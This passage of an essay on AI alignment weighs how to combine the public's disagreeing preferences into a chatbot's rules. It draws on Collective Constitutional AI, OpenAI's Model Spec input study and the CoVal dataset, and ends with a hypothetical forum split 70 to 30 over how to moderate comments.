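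Developers who correct people's answers for bias have to decide what counts as prejudice, which gives them considerable power. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse that power to remove inconvenient feedback. A company could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria before collecting labels, applying them equally to the majority and the minority, and letting outsiders review the exclusions. Someone also has to interpret rights. Rights may rule out deleting a comment because its author is Muslim but still allow both A and B, since one side can appeal to equal treatment and the other to protection from intimidation.

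A company could reduce the influence of raters' bias by changing the question it asks them, instead of judging individual raters. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Someone choosing a moderation rule this way would not know whether they would be Muslim or Lutheran, the author of a comment or its target. They could not favour themselves, but two impartial people could still disagree. One might worry most about moderators who apply rules unequally, and the other about being driven off the forum.

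### Public input into written principles

A company could ask the public to write the rules rather than judge individual responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model evaluates responses against written principles. The Collective Intelligence Project thought the public would find such principles easier to understand and oversee than traditional training methods.

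Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a sample of about 1,000 adults in the United States, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. The public's preferences partly overlapped with Anthropic's in-house constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that the new model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks.

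Those results show that a company can train a capable model on rules from the public, but not that people who voted against a rule accepted it, or that participants would have agreed with how the model applied it. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* points out that it is often unclear whether a principle has been upheld, or what to do when two principles conflict. A rule that the chatbot should be fair to all groups might win nearly everyone's vote, but supporters of A and B could each claim that it favours their answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that many participatory methods look for statements that different groups agree on, and so give people little chance to argue about the rest.

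OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking people about specific responses and then using their answers to revise its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A model wrote three of the responses to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

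OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its rules, the Model Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% could hide people who are persistently in the minority. Everyone might agree with the model 80% of the time, or half might agree 95% of the time and the other half only 65%. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. The model might have matched many of the participants' rankings without seeing the Model Spec, and testing it without the document would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

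Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. It focused on widely shared preferences and left disagreement among participants for future research. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI gathered evidence about public opinion from the participants but kept the authority to decide.

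Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) preserved more of the disagreement in a follow-up, *CoVal*. They released about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 of the prompts, based on what participants wanted a chatbot to do or avoid. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while a core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. The researchers say the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

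In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list supports both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core list contains neither, so it leaves out the dispute over whether to condemn the manager. Its instructions are to warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only job advertisements.

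Participants gave a negative rating to the criterion of helping the manager as far as the law allows. Under a rights-based approach, the company should reject that criterion regardless of its rating. A criterion's average rating can also hide disagreement among participants, as average toxicity ratings did.

When Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses, the criteria described participants' pooled view better than their individual views. Scores based on either list matched the combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, but matched individual choices only a little over 60% of the time.

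Even with written principles, someone has to decide whose principles to include, which one takes priority and who interprets them. Disagreement that would have appeared in preference labels can appear in each of these decisions instead.

### A fairness question with 30% dissent

Suppose a forum asks a representative sample of 1,000 members about the two comments, and 700 prefer A and 300 prefer B. Both groups understand the question, give the same answers a month later and explain their reasons. None of the reasons is plainly prejudiced, and the forum's lawyers believe either policy would respect members' rights. The forum wants one chatbot to advise all its moderators.

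The forum could have the chatbot give everyone the majority's answer. This is simple and consistent, and most members would approve. Whether it is fair to the other 300 depends partly on how other questions are decided. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. If a different 30% dissents on each of 20 such questions, the average member loses six, but if the same 300 people dissent every time, they lose all 20. The case for majority rule would be especially weak if most of those 300 were Muslims, who have the most at stake in how moderators treat hostile comments.

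The chatbot could instead explain both views and let the moderator choose. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest giving views equal space when they are equally well justified, and space in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. A 70% majority alone does not establish such a consensus, so the forum would have to judge the arguments. Explaining both views helps someone who wants to understand the dispute, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with the comment. As with personal chatbots, the outcome would then depend on which moderator was on duty.

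The forum could also ask an accountable body to set a rule, such as a council elected by members, with some seats reserved for groups that often face abuse. The council would hear from both sides, publish its reasons, consider appeals and review the rule after a year. The council might require identical treatment except when a group is facing a harassment campaign, a compromise that neither A nor B offered. Raters would apply the council's rule when judging the chatbot's responses.

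A council is slow, could be unrepresentative, and can't debate every prompt. Some of the 300 might still reject its rule, but they would know who made it, why, and how to challenge it. For a recurring dispute that affects people who never use the chatbot, this process justifies a single norm better than a 70% vote alone. The majority's answer may be good enough as a temporary default while the council deliberates, or for minor questions that nobody appeals.

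In either case, the forum should keep the 300 dissenting answers and the reasons behind them. If Muslim members start leaving after the rule takes effect, the council could check whether the dissenters had predicted it.
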